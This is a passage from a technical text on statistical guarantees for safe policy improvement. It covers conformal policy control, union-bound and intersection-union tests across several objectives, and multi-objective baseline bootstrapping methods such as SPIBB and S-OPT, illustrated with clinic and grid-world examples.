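A user with an absolute limit may already have a policy that meets it, and may want to know how far a new policy can depart from the old one. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, start from a safe policy π₀ whose expected loss is assumed to be at most α, and an optimised policy π₁ that nobody has tested. They combine the two by limiting the ratio of their action probabilities:

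π^β(a|s) is proportional to min( π₁(a|s), β · π₀(a|s) )

A small β reproduces the safe policy, and a large β reproduces the optimised one. In the clinic, where π₀ is the baseline and π₁ is the reversed policy, the intermediate policies are as follows.

| β | Probability of B | Side effects | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.060 | 0.54 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.067 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.075 | 0.60 |
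| 2 | 0.67 | 0.083 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.090 | 0.66 |

The algorithm chooses β from logged data. Starting with the smallest value, it estimates the risk of each intermediate policy by reweighting the recorded losses and adding one imaginary future case with the largest weight and the worst possible loss. It stops at the last β before this estimate rises above α. Suppose the clinic sets α at 0.07 and has 1,000 records that split exactly as expected. The algorithm stops at a β of about 0.58 and gives B to 37% of patients, for a true side-effect rate of 0.068.

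A high-probability test could be far stricter with the same records. Hoeffding's 95% upper bound on the baseline's own side-effect rate is 0.099, so a test that used it could not certify even the baseline at 0.07. The reason for the difference is that Prinster and colleagues guarantee only an average. If B is the largest possible loss, their theorem states that

E[loss] ≤ α + max(α, B − α) · ε

where ε measures how much, in relative terms, the chosen β changes on average when one record replaces another. With α = 0.07 and B = 1, an ε of 0.01 would add about 0.009 to the limit. The expectation covers the random log as well as the next patient. A procedure that chose a policy with 5% side effects for half of all logs and one with 9% for the other half would have an average of exactly 7%. With 1,000 records in the clinic, roughly four logs in ten lead to a policy with a true rate above 7%.

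Prinster and colleagues point out that neither kind of guarantee is always stronger. If the average rate is at most 7%, up to half of all logs could still lead to a rate of 14% or above. A 95% guarantee of at most 7% allows any rate in the remaining 5% of logs, so the average could be as high as 11.7%. A company that releases many policies and can tolerate an occasional bad one may reasonably prefer a guarantee on the average, while a hospital that will make the change only once has more reason to want the high-probability guarantee.

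The guarantee depends heavily on the assumption that the safe policy π₀ has a true risk below α. The algorithm can check whether π₀'s adjusted risk in the data is below α, but passing that check does not prove the assumption. If the check fails, the algorithm uses π₀ anyway. Setting α equal to the baseline's measured risk would make the limit relative to the baseline, but would again treat a measured average as a true value.

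In an experiment on designing artificial sequences that imitate biological molecules, the share of infeasible designs rose above 80% without the method, while the method kept the risk under control. Moderate limits, with α above 0.6, led to slightly better designs, probably because the search wasted fewer trials on infeasible ones. The theorem assumes exact weights, but these take too much computation over repeated rounds, so the experiments used approximations and do not test the theorem exactly. The theorem also does not guarantee a minimum reward. If the optimised policy is worse than the safe one at its main task, the combined policy can stay within its risk limit and still get less reward than the baseline.

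## Dividing the allowed failure probability among several guarantees

The simplest way to turn separate guarantees into a joint one is to make each of them stricter. If a clinic wants a failure probability of 5% to cover success and side effects together, it can allow each test 2.5%. The justification is the union bound, which limits the probability that at least one of several events happens to the sum of their separate probabilities. If Eₖ is the event that the confidence bound for objective k is wrong, then

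Pr(E₁ or E₂ or … or E_d) ≤ Pr(E₁) + Pr(E₂) + … + Pr(E_d)

An equal split allows each of the d objectives a failure probability of δ/d, so that the sum is at most δ. Statisticians call this the Bonferroni correction. It holds however the errors are related, so the clinic does not have to know whether a mistake about success makes a mistake about side effects more likely.

Splitting δ among d objectives multiplies the number of records that Hoeffding's inequality requires by less than d, because that number grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ. The factor is ln(d/δ) / ln(1/δ), which at δ = 0.05 is about 1.23 for two objectives, 1.77 for ten and 2.54 for a hundred. The clinic's reversed policy, which needed 1,665 patients when success was the only objective, would need about 2,050 if success had to share δ with one other objective. A t-test requires far fewer records to begin with, but its factors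 are larger, at about 1.42, 2.45 and 4 for the same numbers of objectives.

How much of the allowance this split wastes depends on how often the errors occur together. Ten independent tests at 0.5% each have a 4.9% chance of at least one error, so the split uses nearly all of the allowance. If the ten errors always occurred together, the chance would be only 0.5%, and the tests would be stricter than the clinic needed.

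### One candidate that has to pass every test

The test-based method of Satija and colleagues gives each objective δ/d. This split is unnecessary for a single candidate that the user fixed before looking at the test data.

Suppose the clinic chose its candidate from other records and will release it only if it passes both tests, each at 5%. Whether the candidate causes too many side effects is a fact about the treatments, and does not vary with the test records. If it does cause too many, releasing it is an error, but the clinic can make that error only if the side-effect test passes wrongly. The probability of this is at most 5%. The success test cannot raise that probability, because all it can do is block the release. In general, if a candidate violates constraint k, then

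Pr(release) = Pr(every test passes) ≤ Pr(test k passes) ≤ δ

The earlier warning that two separate 5% guarantees can add up to a 10% chance of failure applies only when the returned policy changes with the log. For example, an algorithm might return a policy that harms recovery for 5% of logs and one that causes extra side effects for another 5%. A fixed candidate has the same faults whatever the log contains. The argument also covers a clinic that picks its candidate from one part of the log and tests it on the rest, since the candidate no longer changes once testing begins.

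Statisticians call this procedure an intersection-union test. Berger proposed it in *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling* (1980) for buyers who accept a product only if it meets several standards. His example was upholstery fabric, which had to meet nine standards for properties such as strength, colourfastness and flammability. A realistic joint model of all nine measurements would be very hard to build, but the buyer can test each one separately at the full level. Berger had found no earlier description of the method in the literature on hypothesis testing or quality control.

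He also proved that, under mild conditions, the error rate of the whole procedure reaches exactly the level of the single tests. The worst case is a product that just misses one standard and is excellent on all the others. In the clinic, this would be a policy that cures far more patients but slightly exceeds the limit on side effects. The policy is almost certain to pass the success test, so only the side-effect test protects against accepting it.

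Drug regulators follow the same rule. *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, uses the term co-primary endpoints for outcomes that must all improve before a drug counts as effective. A migraine drug, for instance, may have to increase both the share of patients without pain after two hours and the share without their most bothersome other symptom. The guidance requires no adjustment of the error level, because a drug can succeed only by improving every co-primary endpoint.

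It also rejects the opposite idea, that each test could be looser because passing both is hard. With two independent tests, each allowed an error rate of about 22%, a drug that relieved neither symptom would pass both only 5% of the time. But a drug that relieved pain and not the other symptom could pass both up to 22% of the time. Looser tests therefore can't provide the joint guarantee, which must protect against a candidate that fails any one requirement, not only one that fails them all.

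The tests can have different levels. If a hospital allows a 1% error probability in the test for deaths and 5% in the test for spending, a policy that raises deaths has at most a 1% chance of release. The failure probability of the whole procedure is at most 5%, not the 6% obtained by adding the two levels.

### When the full level is not enough

The argument requires every test to pass. If one success is enough, each extra test is another chance to succeed by luck. The FDA's example is a burn treatment that could qualify either by closing wounds faster or by reducing scars. If each test has a 2.5% error rate, a useless drug has about a 5% chance of qualifying with two independent tests and about a 22% chance with ten.

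Product trials often combine both kinds of rule. In *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner*, Schultzberg (2026) describes trials in which at least one success metric must improve and every guardrail, a metric the company wants to protect, must pass a non-inferiority test. With two success metrics and ten guardrails, Schultzberg divides the error level of 0.05 by two rather than twelve, so each success metric gets 0.025 instead of about 0.004.

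Part of his explanation does not apply to the joint guarantee. He reasons that if a guardrail passes by mistake but a success metric has truly improved, releasing the change was still correct. Under the joint guarantee, releasing it is an error because the change makes a protected outcome worse. Berger's argument still supports his division by two, provided that each guardrail test runs at the full level rather than a looser one. Schultzberg also notes that the tests used to decide whether to abort a trial need a correction across all metrics. Without one, if a change harms none of ten metrics, independent 5% tests for deterioration would still raise at least one false alarm in about 40% of trials.

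A correction is also necessary when the user tests several candidates on the same data, but δ only has to be divided by the number of candidates, T, and not by the number of objectives as well. If each candidate has to pass all its tests at level δ/T, each bad candidate has at most a δ/T chance of passing, and the union bound limits the chance that any bad candidate passes to δ. *SNPL* divides by both numbers in its finite-sample bound. This makes every bound for every policy valid at once, which is a stronger guarantee than this purpose requires. In *SNPL*'s text-message experiment, which had 2,949 policies and two outcomes, correcting for policies alone would need roughly 6% fewer records than correcting for both.

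Satija and colleagues divide the allowed failure probability δ among the objectives but not among the candidate policies. Their algorithm mixes an optimised policy with the baseline in ten proportions, tests the mixtures on the same data and returns the best one that passes. Their proof applies the union bound to the objectives of a single policy, so it does not cover the choice among ten. With two objectives, testing each at δ/2 allows a failure probability of up to 5δ, though the actual probability is probably much lower because the mixtures resemble one another. In the clinic, where a small step without slack is as hard to certify as a large one, all ten mixtures would pass or fail a t-test on paired differences together.

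If the clinic publishes a confidence bound for every objective, all the bounds need to be right together, because a reader may pick out whichever number looks most striking. The intersection-union argument doesn't ensure this, since its guarantee covers only the decision to release. Schultzberg favours the Bonferroni correction largely because it produces such bounds for every metric with a simple change of level. Berger and Hsu (1996), in *Bioequivalence trials, intersection-union tests*, warn against carelessly translating between tests and intervals, and reject the common belief that a bioequivalence test with a 5% error rate generally corresponds to a 90% confidence set.

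The Bayesian form of the guarantee also needs separate treatment. If the clinic is 95% sure, given its log, that a policy meets each of two limits, and its uncertainties about them are independent, it is only about 90% sure that the policy meets both. The clinic can instead compute the joint probability directly, as in the earlier calculation that gave 98%. A clinic that repeats the procedure every year takes a new risk each time, even if it never needs to split δ within a year.

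### The cost in missed improvements

Requiring a policy to pass every test lowers the chance of releasing a good policy, without raising the chance of releasing a bad one. The power of a test is the probability that a good policy passes it. If each test has power 0.8 and the results are independent, a good policy passes both of two tests 64% of the time and all of ten tests about 11% of the time.

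More data can restore the power. The table gives the number of records needed for 80% overall power, as a multiple of the number needed for one test. It assumes independent, equally difficult tests with normally distributed estimates and δ = 0.05.

| Constraints | Chance that all pass at 80% each | Records for 80% overall, tests at δ | Records for 80% overall, tests at δ/d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 1 | 1 |
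| 2 | 64% | 1.36 | 1.67 |
| 10 | 11% | 2.16 | 3.41 |
| 100 | almost 0 | 3.26 | 6.09 |

With ten constraints, a user who unnecessarily splits the allowed failure probability δ collects over 50% more data than the decision requires. Even without the split, the constraints more than double the amount of data needed.

The FDA advises planning for a power of about 90% on each of two co-primary endpoints, and discourages using more than two unless the clinical reason is very strong. Schultzberg and colleagues apply the union bound to the probabilities of missing an improvement. To reach an overall power of 1 − β with G guardrails, they plan each test for a power of 1 − β/(G + 1). With ten guardrails and a target of 80%, each test needs a power of about 98%.

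These figures are too high when one constraint is much harder to certify than the rest. For example, the clinic's policy of always giving B to the first group and never to the second raises success from 0.54 to 0.60 and cuts side effects from 0.06 to 0.05. With paired differences and a normal approximation, the success test needs about 2,400 patients to reach 80% power, while the side-effect test needs about 7,180. With 7,180 patients, the success test passes more than 99% of the time, so requiring it as well adds almost nothing to the number of patients needed.

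Correlation between the estimates can raise or lower the chance that both tests pass. Two tests with 80% power each pass together at most 80% of the time, if they always agree, and at least 60%, if they never fail together. Importance weighting tends to lower this chance when one test is for a benefit and the other for a harm. If the log happens to contain too many patients with high weights, the estimates of success and of side effects both rise, which helps the first test and hurts the second. For the reversed policy, the two estimated differences have a correlation of about 0.25 if the outcomes are independent within each treatment. With 80% power for each test, that correlation would lower the joint power to about 62%, from 64% if the tests were independent.

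Without slack, an objective that the new policy leaves unchanged passes an accurate 5% test only 5% of the time, so a policy that leaves several objectives unchanged will almost never be released.

### Unequal shares, ordered tests and correlated errors

When the clinic must divide δ, the shares can be unequal. The union bound requires only that they add up to δ and that the clinic choose them before seeing the test data. The FDA suggests basing them on clinical importance or the likelihood of success.

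It is usually better to give more of δ to the constraint that is hardest to certify. Suppose the clinic wants to publish bounds on the changes in both success and side effects for the policy above. If it gives 0.025 to each bound, it needs about 9,120 patients for an 80% chance that the side-effect bound shows an improvement. If it gives 0.045 to side effects and 0.005 to success, it needs only about 7,480 patients for the same chance, and the success bound still shows an improvement about 96% of the time.

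Another option is to test the claims in an order fixed in advance, each at the full δ, and stop at the first test that fails. This avoids splitting δ because the clinic can make a false claim only if the first false claim in the order passes its test, which has probability at most δ. For example, after a policy has passed both safety limits, the clinic can test whether success rose by at least three percentage points, again at 5%.

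The drawback is that once one test fails, no later test can count. The FDA gives an example using p-values, where a p-value is the smallest error level at which a test would still pass. If the first endpoint has a p-value of 0.59 and the second has 0.001, the second does not count, even though it would have passed under a Bonferroni correction.

The same method works for candidates, and it would close the gap left by the ten mixtures. The user tests the mixtures in order, starting with the one closest to the baseline, and requires each to pass every constraint at level δ. When one fails, the user stops and releases the last one that passed. A bad mixture can be released only if the first bad one in the order passes, so the failure probability stays at most δ without dividing δ by ten. This order makes sense when there is slack, because a small step away from the baseline is then easier to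 certify than a large one.

Some methods order the tests by their p-values. The Holm procedure compares the smallest of m p-values with δ/m, the next with δ/(m − 1), and so on until one exceeds its threshold. It is never less powerful than the Bonferroni correction, but it can still be too strict for a release decision. With δ = 0.05 and p-values of 0.03 and 0.04, Holm rejects neither hypothesis because 0.03 is above 0.025, whereas the intersection-union test allows the release. In Schultzberg's analysis of 1,296 experiments at Spotify, Holm and the related Hommel method raised the share of changes released by about four to five percentage points when the correction covered only the success metrics. When it wrongly covered the guardrails too, they did hardly better than Bonferroni.

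Corrections can also use the correlation between outcomes. The large-sample version of *SNPL* estimates how its errors vary together, simulates many sets of errors with that pattern, and finds how wide the margins must be for all the bounds to hold at once in the required share of simulations. For ten outcomes whose estimates have pairwise correlations of 0.5, this narrows the margin at δ = 0.05 from 2.58 standard errors to about 2.45, which reduces the data needed by roughly a tenth. The reduction is larger when many candidate policies are nearly identical. However, the guarantee holds only approximately in a finite sample, while the union bound adds no approximation of its own.

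### One event that covers every objective

Methods that estimate a model of the environment can avoid most of this division. They construct a set of plausible environments, and if the true environment is in that set, every bound derived from the set holds simultaneously for all objectives and policies. The algorithm can therefore search any number of policies without a further correction.

The number of objectives enters only through the reward estimates. Let |S| be the number of states, |A| the number of actions, and n the number of times that the log contains a given action in a given state. In an appendix, Satija and colleagues use separate error limits for the transition probabilities and the rewards:

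e_transition = √( (2/n) · ln( 2|S||A| · 2^|S| / δ′ ) )

e_reward = √( (2/n) · ln( 2|S||A| · d / δ″ ) )

where δ′ + δ″ = δ. The first limits the total error in the probabilities of the next state, and the second limits the error in each reward as a fraction of its largest possible size. Both use the union bound over all states and actions, but d appears only in the second. Choosing δ′ and δ″ so that the two limits are equal gives a single limit:

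e = √( (2/n) · ln( 2|S||A| · (2^|S| + d) / δ ) )

In a grid with 100 states and four actions, 2^|S| is about 10³⁰. At δ = 0.05, the logarithm is about 79, and increasing the number of objectives from one to 17 changes it by less than 10⁻²⁸.

Adding objectives requires little extra data here because estimating the transition model already requires so much. The total error in a set of estimated probabilities can never exceed 2, so the bound on that error is uninformative until it falls to 2, which requires the log to contain the same action in the same state at least 40 times. If the transitions were known exactly, only the reward bound would apply, and a hundred objectives would need about 48% more data than one. This is still far below the 154% increase for direct Hoeffding tests, because the reward bound already covers 400 state-action pairs before any objectives are added.

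### Why many constraints stopped the search

In Satija and colleagues' grid experiment with several kinds of pit, both methods mostly fell back on the baseline once there were more than 16 kinds. If the log d term were the only difficulty that extra objectives added, baseline bootstrapping should have coped with dozens. The experiment used ten random grids, δ = 0.1 and logs of 10 to 2,000 trajectories, with all the user's weight on reaching the goal. With up to 16 kinds of pit, at least one setting of baseline bootstrapping's caution parameter kept the failure rate below δ and gave a larger improvement than the test-based method.

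The log d term is far too small to explain this. More likely, policy changes that are acceptable on every objective become rare. The bootstrapping method allows a policy change in a state only if the estimated model predicts no loss on any objective there. The test-based method builds its candidate with the same rule, so a shortage of acceptable changes would stop both methods.

By a rough calculation, the shortage can develop quickly as objectives are added. With four actions, the probabilities in a state can change in only three independent directions. If each objective independently favoured a random direction, some change would always improve all of them when there are three objectives, but the probability of such a change existing would fall to 69% for five, 9% for ten and 0.2% for 17. Improving every objective is easier in real grids, since one detour can avoid several kinds of pit,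 and ten grids are too few to show that 17 objectives is a general limit.

The rule is also stricter than the joint guarantee, which concerns only the totals. In the clinic, the rule would allow the switch to B in the first group, where success rises and side effects stay the same. It would forbid giving less B to the second group, because that reduces cures as well as side effects. The policy that improves both totals needs both changes, so a method that checks each state separately would never produce it.

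## Keeping to the baseline where data are thin: multi-objective baseline bootstrapping

Baseline bootstrapping works state by state because a log covers some states far better than others. A hospital may have thousands of records of a common dose for a common condition, but only three of a rare dose for a rare condition. The method copies the baseline only where records are scarce, so it can still improve on the baseline elsewhere.

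### Copying the baseline below a threshold

Laroche and colleagues introduced the method for a single reward, under the name safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB). SPIBB first fits a model of the environment to the log. If the log contains n(s, a) records of action a in state s, the estimated probability of moving to state s′ is the share of those records in which s′ came next. The estimated reward is the average reward in those records.

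SPIBB's theory, like the method of Petrik and colleagues, relies on a set of plausible environments that contains the true one with probability at least 1 − δ. An environment is in the set if, for every state and action, its transition probabilities differ from the fitted ones by at most an error limit e(s, a) in total, and its reward differs from the fitted reward by at most e(s, a) times the largest possible reward.

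Ideally, the algorithm would look at all the policies that are at most ζ worse than the baseline in every plausible environment, and choose the one with the highest return in the fitted model. That search is intractable, so SPIBB uses a simpler rule. The user picks a count N, and the new policy must satisfy

π(a|s) = π_b(a|s) whenever n(s, a) < N

Suppose the baseline chooses among three actions with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and the log has too few records of the last one. The algorithm keeps that action's probability at 0.2 and gives the remaining 0.8 to whichever of the other two has the higher estimated value. It does this in every state, recomputes the values under the new policy, and repeats until the policy stops changing.

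Laroche and colleagues proved that the result is at most ζ worse than the baseline, with probability at least 1 − δ, where

ζ = (4·v_max / (1 − γ)) · √( (2/N) · ln( 2|S||A| · 2^|S| / δ ) ) − G

Here v_max is the largest absolute value a return can take, and G is the improvement over the baseline in the fitted model. An earlier bound by Petrik and colleagues depended on how many times the rarest combination of state and action appears in the log. Simão and colleagues point out that this count is almost always zero, even in very small problems. SPIBB's bound depends instead on N, which the user can choose.

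An N large enough to make the bound useful can require an enormous log. Scholl and colleagues calculated N for Wet Chicken, a test problem with only 25 states and five actions, in which a boat has to stay close to a waterfall without going over it. For a slack of 8, when the baseline's return is about 30, they report N = 1,832,114, leaving out G. But that figure matches the formula at δ = 0.95. At the intended δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 2.07 million. The policy could change an action's probability in a state only if the log contained at least that many records of that action in that state. In their experiments on Wet Chicken, SPIBB performed best with N = 7, at which the bound is useless.

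Laroche and colleagues also tried a variant that can lower the probability of a rare action but not raise it. The variant has no safety theorem, but it was even safer than the original in their experiments.

### A budget for uncertain changes

SPIBB's threshold is abrupt. With one record too few, the probability of an action cannot change at all, and with one more it can change completely. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replaced the threshold with a budget ε for each state:

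Σ_a e(s, a) · |π(a|s) − π_b(a|s)| ≤ ε

Their method, Soft-SPIBB, weights every change in probability by the uncertainty about the action. Moving probability m from one action to another uses up m times the sum of their errors. For the theorem that matters most here, the error is

e(s, a) = √( (2/n(s, a)) · ln( 2|S||A| / δ ) )

so four times as many records halve the cost of a change. SPIBB is the special case in which the error is infinite for actions below the threshold and ε/2 for the others. The probabilities in a state can change by at most 2 in total, so the budget then allows any change to the well-recorded actions.

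Nadjahi and colleagues compared the methods on randomly generated environments with 50 states and four actions. Soft-SPIBB outperformed SPIBB both on average and in the worst 1% of runs. In those worst runs, Soft-SPIBB fell slightly below the baseline only when the baseline was close to optimal and the log had fewer than 20 trajectories.

### A separate constraint for each objective

Satija and colleagues extended Soft-SPIBB to several objectives with an optimisation problem that they call S-OPT. In every state s, it chooses the action probabilities that

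maximise Σ_a π(a|s) · q_λ(s, a)

subject to

Σ_a e(s, a) · |π(a|s) − π_b(a|s)| ≤ ε

Σ_a π(a|s) · Aₖ(s, a) ≥ 0 for every k from 1 to d

Here q_λ(s, a) is the estimated value of taking action a and then following the current policy, with the objectives combined using the user's weights λ. The advantage Aₖ(s, a) is the gain in objective k from taking action a once and then following the baseline, compared with following the baseline from the start. The baseline's average advantage is zero in every state, and it uses none of the budget, so it always satisfies the constraints.

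The case for the advantage constraints rests on the performance difference lemma. For any policy π,

ρₖ(π) − ρₖ(π_b) = Σ_s D(s) · Σ_a π(a|s) · Aₖ(s, a)

where D(s) is the expected number of visits to state s under π, with later visits discounted.

To prove the lemma, let V(s) be the baseline's expected return on objective k from state s onwards. The advantage of the action at step t is, on average, rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ). We add up these advantages over an episode under π, multiplying the one at step t by γᵗ. The term γᵗ⁺¹V(sₜ₊₁) from each step cancels the matching negative term from the next step. This leaves the discounted sum of rewards under π minus the baseline's return, V(s₀). Grouping the advantages by state gives the formula.

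Because visits cannot be negative, the new policy is no worse than the baseline on objective k in the fitted model if the average advantage on that objective is at least zero in every state. An algorithm that maximises a single reward needs no separate constraint to keep that reward from falling below the baseline's, because it can always choose the baseline. With several objectives, maximising the weighted sum ensures only that the sum does not fall. Each objective needs its own constraint because the lemma applies to each one separately.

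As the clinic with two patient groups showed, checking each state separately can rule out a policy that improves every total. But how often each state is visited depends on the true environment, which is uncertain. A policy that offsets losses in some states with gains in others is safe only if the visits are close to the estimate. Requiring an average advantage of at least zero in every state works however often each state is visited.

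Satija and colleagues solve S-OPT as a linear program, which standard software can handle quickly. In their grid experiments, a run took about five seconds, compared with three for methods that ignored uncertainty.

### Three actions and two objectives

A single state with three actions, X, Y and Z, shows how the constraints interact. The policies in the last two columns put all the weight on reward and have a budget of ε = 0.05.

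| Action | Baseline | Reward advantage | Safety advantage | Error | Budget only | Full program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.4 | 2 | −1 | 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Y | 0.4 | −1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Z | 0.2 | −2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

With the budget alone, the best use of each unit is to move probability from Y to X. Each unit of probability moved adds 3 to the reward and uses 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 of the budget, so the budget allows a move of 0.25. The reward rises by 0.65 × 2 − 0.15 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.75, and safety changes by −0.65 + 0.2 × 2 = −0.25.

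The full program takes 0.15 from Y and gives 0.10 to X and 0.05 to Z. This uses the whole budget, since 0.01 + 0.015 + 0.025 = 0.05. Safety stays the same, since −0.5 + 0.25 × 2 = 0, and the reward rises by 0.25, a third of the gain possible without protecting safety. Z has the lowest reward and the fewest records, but it uses half of the budget because only Z can make up for the harm from X.

Giving safety the same weight as reward would not change either policy. The budget-only policy would still lose 0.25 on safety, and its combined score would still rise by 0.5.

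SPIBB's threshold could block the joint improvement. If Z had too few records, its probability would have to stay at 0.2, and any increase in X would reduce safety. With all the weight on reward, the baseline would then be the best policy that satisfied the advantage constraints. The soft budget makes an improvement possible because it allows a small change in the probability of an action with few records.

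### The worst loss that the theorem allows

The claim that the full program loses nothing on safety is true only in the fitted model. For the true environment, Satija and colleagues state that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every objective satisfies

ρₖ(π) − ρₖ(π_b) ≥ −ε · v_max / (1 − γ)

By the lemma, the true change in each objective depends on the true advantages, each of which is an estimate plus an error. The advantage constraint keeps the estimated part from being negative. If the error in the value of each action is at most e(s, a) · v_max, the budget constraint limits the loss from these errors to ε · v_max per visit. Discounted visits add up to 1/(1 − γ), which gives the bound.

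In the three-action example with a single decision, γ is 0 and the bound is 0.05 · v_max. The reward values of X and Z differ by 4, so a v_max that covers both objectives is at least 2. The true safety of the new policy could therefore be 0.1 below the baseline's, even if all the assumptions hold.

The bound is much weaker for longer problems. Satija and colleagues used γ = 0.99 in their grids, so the theorem guarantees a loss of at most 100 · ε · v_max. All returns lie between −v_max and v_max, so no policy can be worse than another by more than 2 · v_max, and the bound is informative only if ε is below 0.02. At ε = 0.01, it still allows a loss of half the range. The experiments also used budgets of ε = 0.1 and 1.0, for which the theorem allows losses of 10 and 100 times v_max, so it does not guarantee any low failure rate observed at those settings.

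The objectives' different scales cause a further difficulty. In the grids, reaching the goal earns 1,000, while a step in a pit costs 1. Discounted pit costs cannot exceed 100, so if both objectives share a v_max of 1,000, the bound is useless for the pits unless ε is below 0.001. A separate v_max for each objective would avoid this.

A budget small enough for a useful guarantee leaves little room to change the policy. Suppose a grid with 100 states and four actions has 1,000 records of every action in every state. With two objectives and δ = 0.1, each error is about 0.14, even if it covers only the uncertainty about values, not the larger uncertainty about whole sets of transition probabilities. A budget of 0.01 then lets the algorithm move about 3.6 percentage points of probability from one action to another. To guarantee a loss of at most 1% of the range, the user would have to cut the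 budget to 0.0002, which would allow a move of less than a tenth of a percentage point.

### A gap in the proof

Satija and colleagues take their bound from a theorem by Nadjahi and colleagues that requires the advantage constraint. The original Soft-SPIBB algorithms satisfy that constraint only if they stop after one round of improvement. Nadjahi and colleagues tested this one-round version and found that it was no safer in practice and performed worse on large logs.

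For algorithms that continue, they relied on a different theorem, which assumes that uncertainty grows by a factor of less than 1/γ from one step to the next. Scholl and colleagues disproved that assumption with an environment where one state leads to m others with equal probability. Each of these receives about 1/m of the records, so its uncertainty is about √m times that of the first state. With m = 2, this violates the assumption whenever γ is above about 0.71. Scholl and colleagues also tested the random environments that Nadjahi and colleagues had used, and found no case with γ above 0.6 in which the assumption held for every state and action.

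S-OPT does not need that assumption, but the theorem it uses has another weakness. Its proof applies Hoeffding's inequality, which is for averages of independent outcomes, to the value of an action in the fitted model. That value is not such an average because it also depends on the estimates for every later state. An action with thousands of records can lead to a state with only three, and the action's error bound does not reflect the uncertainty about what happens next.

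Scholl and colleagues repaired the theorem by averaging the logged returns that the baseline earned after taking action a in state s. These returns must be independent of each other, as they are when they come from independent episodes. S-OPT calculates its advantages from the fitted model, so its guarantee appears to have the same gap. Calculating them from logged returns, with an error bound that covers all d objectives, should close the gap, and the problem would remain a linear program. In the experiments by Scholl and colleagues, the repaired single-reward algorithm performed only slightly worse than the original.

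### Failure rates on random grids

Because the theorem guarantees so little at practical settings, most of the evidence for S-OPT has to come from the grid experiment. Satija and colleagues generated 100 random 10-by-10 grids. An agent starts in one corner and tries to reach the opposite corner within 200 steps. Each move succeeds with a probability that varies across the grid, and otherwise the agent stays where it is. Each cell contains a pit with probability 0.3. The two objectives are to reach the goal quickly and to spend little time in pits.

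The researchers combined four qualities of baseline with three sets of user weights, which gave 12 settings and 1,200 runs for each size of log. The logs had 10, 50, 500 or 2,000 trajectories, and δ was 0.1. The researchers knew the true environment, so they could compute exactly whether a new policy was worse than the baseline on either objective. They counted any such policy as a failure.

| Method | Protects each objective | Allows for uncertainty | Average failure rate |
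|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | No | No | High at every log size |
| Weighted sum with advantage constraints | Yes | No | High for small logs, lower for large ones |
| S-OPT | Yes | Yes, with a budget | Below 10% at every log size |
| H-OPT, the test-based method | Yes | Yes, with a test | Below 10% at every log size |

More data did not fix the plain weighted sum's failures, because they come from the trade-off between objectives rather than from poor estimates. Advantage constraints address the trade-off, but they depend on advantages estimated from the log, which are often wrong with 10 trajectories. S-OPT adds the budget to the same constraints, so the difference between its results and those of the constraints alone is good evidence that the budget prevents failures caused by scarce data.

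Both S-OPT and H-OPT improved more on the baseline as the logs grew. S-OPT failed more often with a budget of 1.0 than with 0.1. A Lagrangian method tested on the same grids often failed when the logs were small.

When Satija and colleagues tuned the settings of both methods, S-OPT improved more than H-OPT with the same amount of data, and its failure rate stayed below 10%. For each setting, they tried several values on one grid, discarded those that made the policy's true performance worse than the baseline's, and kept the value with the largest true improvement. A hospital with only a log could not do this, because it cannot check which budgets would have caused harm. The results with fixed budgets are therefore the better guide to what a user could expect, although they do not show how to choose the budget for a different problem.

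The failure rates are also averages over 12 settings, so the rate in some settings could still exceed 10% when the average is below it. Satija and colleagues observed that the task becomes harder as the baseline gets better, because there is less room to improve without making something worse.

### Unknown baselines and large state spaces

S-OPT needs the baseline's action probabilities, and its theory covers only problems with a finite number of states. The theorem by Simão and colleagues for baselines estimated from the log shows how much certainty a user loses without those probabilities. If the guarantee for a known baseline has slack ζ and failure probability δ, the guarantee for an estimated one has failure probability δ + 2δ′ and slack

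ζ + (2·r_max / (1 − γ)) · √( (3|S||A| + 4·ln(1/δ′)) / 2M )

where M is the number of trajectories, r_max is the largest possible reward and the user chooses δ′. For a problem with 100 states and four actions, 2,000 trajectories and δ′ = 0.01, the extra slack is about 55% of the whole range of possible returns. Reducing it to 5% would take about 244,000 trajectories. In the experiments of Simão and colleagues, estimating the baseline cost little performance, so the formula is probably far too pessimistic.

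When states are continuous, such as the position and speed of a vehicle, almost no state occurs twice, so simple counts are useless. Nadjahi and colleagues instead estimated how many records were close to each state and action, and used a neural network to estimate values. No safety theorem covers this version, but they tested it on a simulated helicopter with 300 training runs. With 10,000 records and well-chosen settings, its average performance over the worst 10% of runs was higher than the baseline's average.

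A user can also divide a continuous problem into a finite number of states, as Satija and colleagues did in their sepsis experiment. They note that the guarantees then hold only if the states keep the Markov property. Grouping patients who look similar but respond differently can break that property, and adding more records would not fix this.

### Tighter error limits

Scholl and colleagues tried to make the guarantee more useful by replacing Hoeffding's inequality with one by Maurer and Pontil that uses the measured variance of the returns. The Maurer and Pontil inequality gives narrower limits when the variance is low and the log is large, but wider ones when there are few records.

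They compared the two versions in Wet Chicken, using the repaired form of Soft-SPIBB with a budget of 0.01. The baseline's return was 29.5, and the guaranteed minimum was 21.5. With a log of 10,000 steps, both versions averaged 29.7 in the worst 1% of 10,000 runs. With a million steps, the Hoeffding version reached 32.1 and the variance-based version 35.4, so the tighter limits more than doubled the gain over the baseline, from 2.6 to 5.9. With 100,000 steps, they raised the gain only from 0.9 to 1.4.

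The guarantee held in every run, which suggests it is still too loose. Halving the budget raised the guaranteed return to 25.5 but lowered the variance-based result at a million steps from 35.4 to 33.2. A rival method that estimates the uncertainty of each value directly did better, with a worst-case average of 38.0 and a guaranteed return of 37.6. That guarantee depends on approximations, including normally distributed values, so it is weaker evidence of safety than its precision suggests.

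### Blocking unsafe actions

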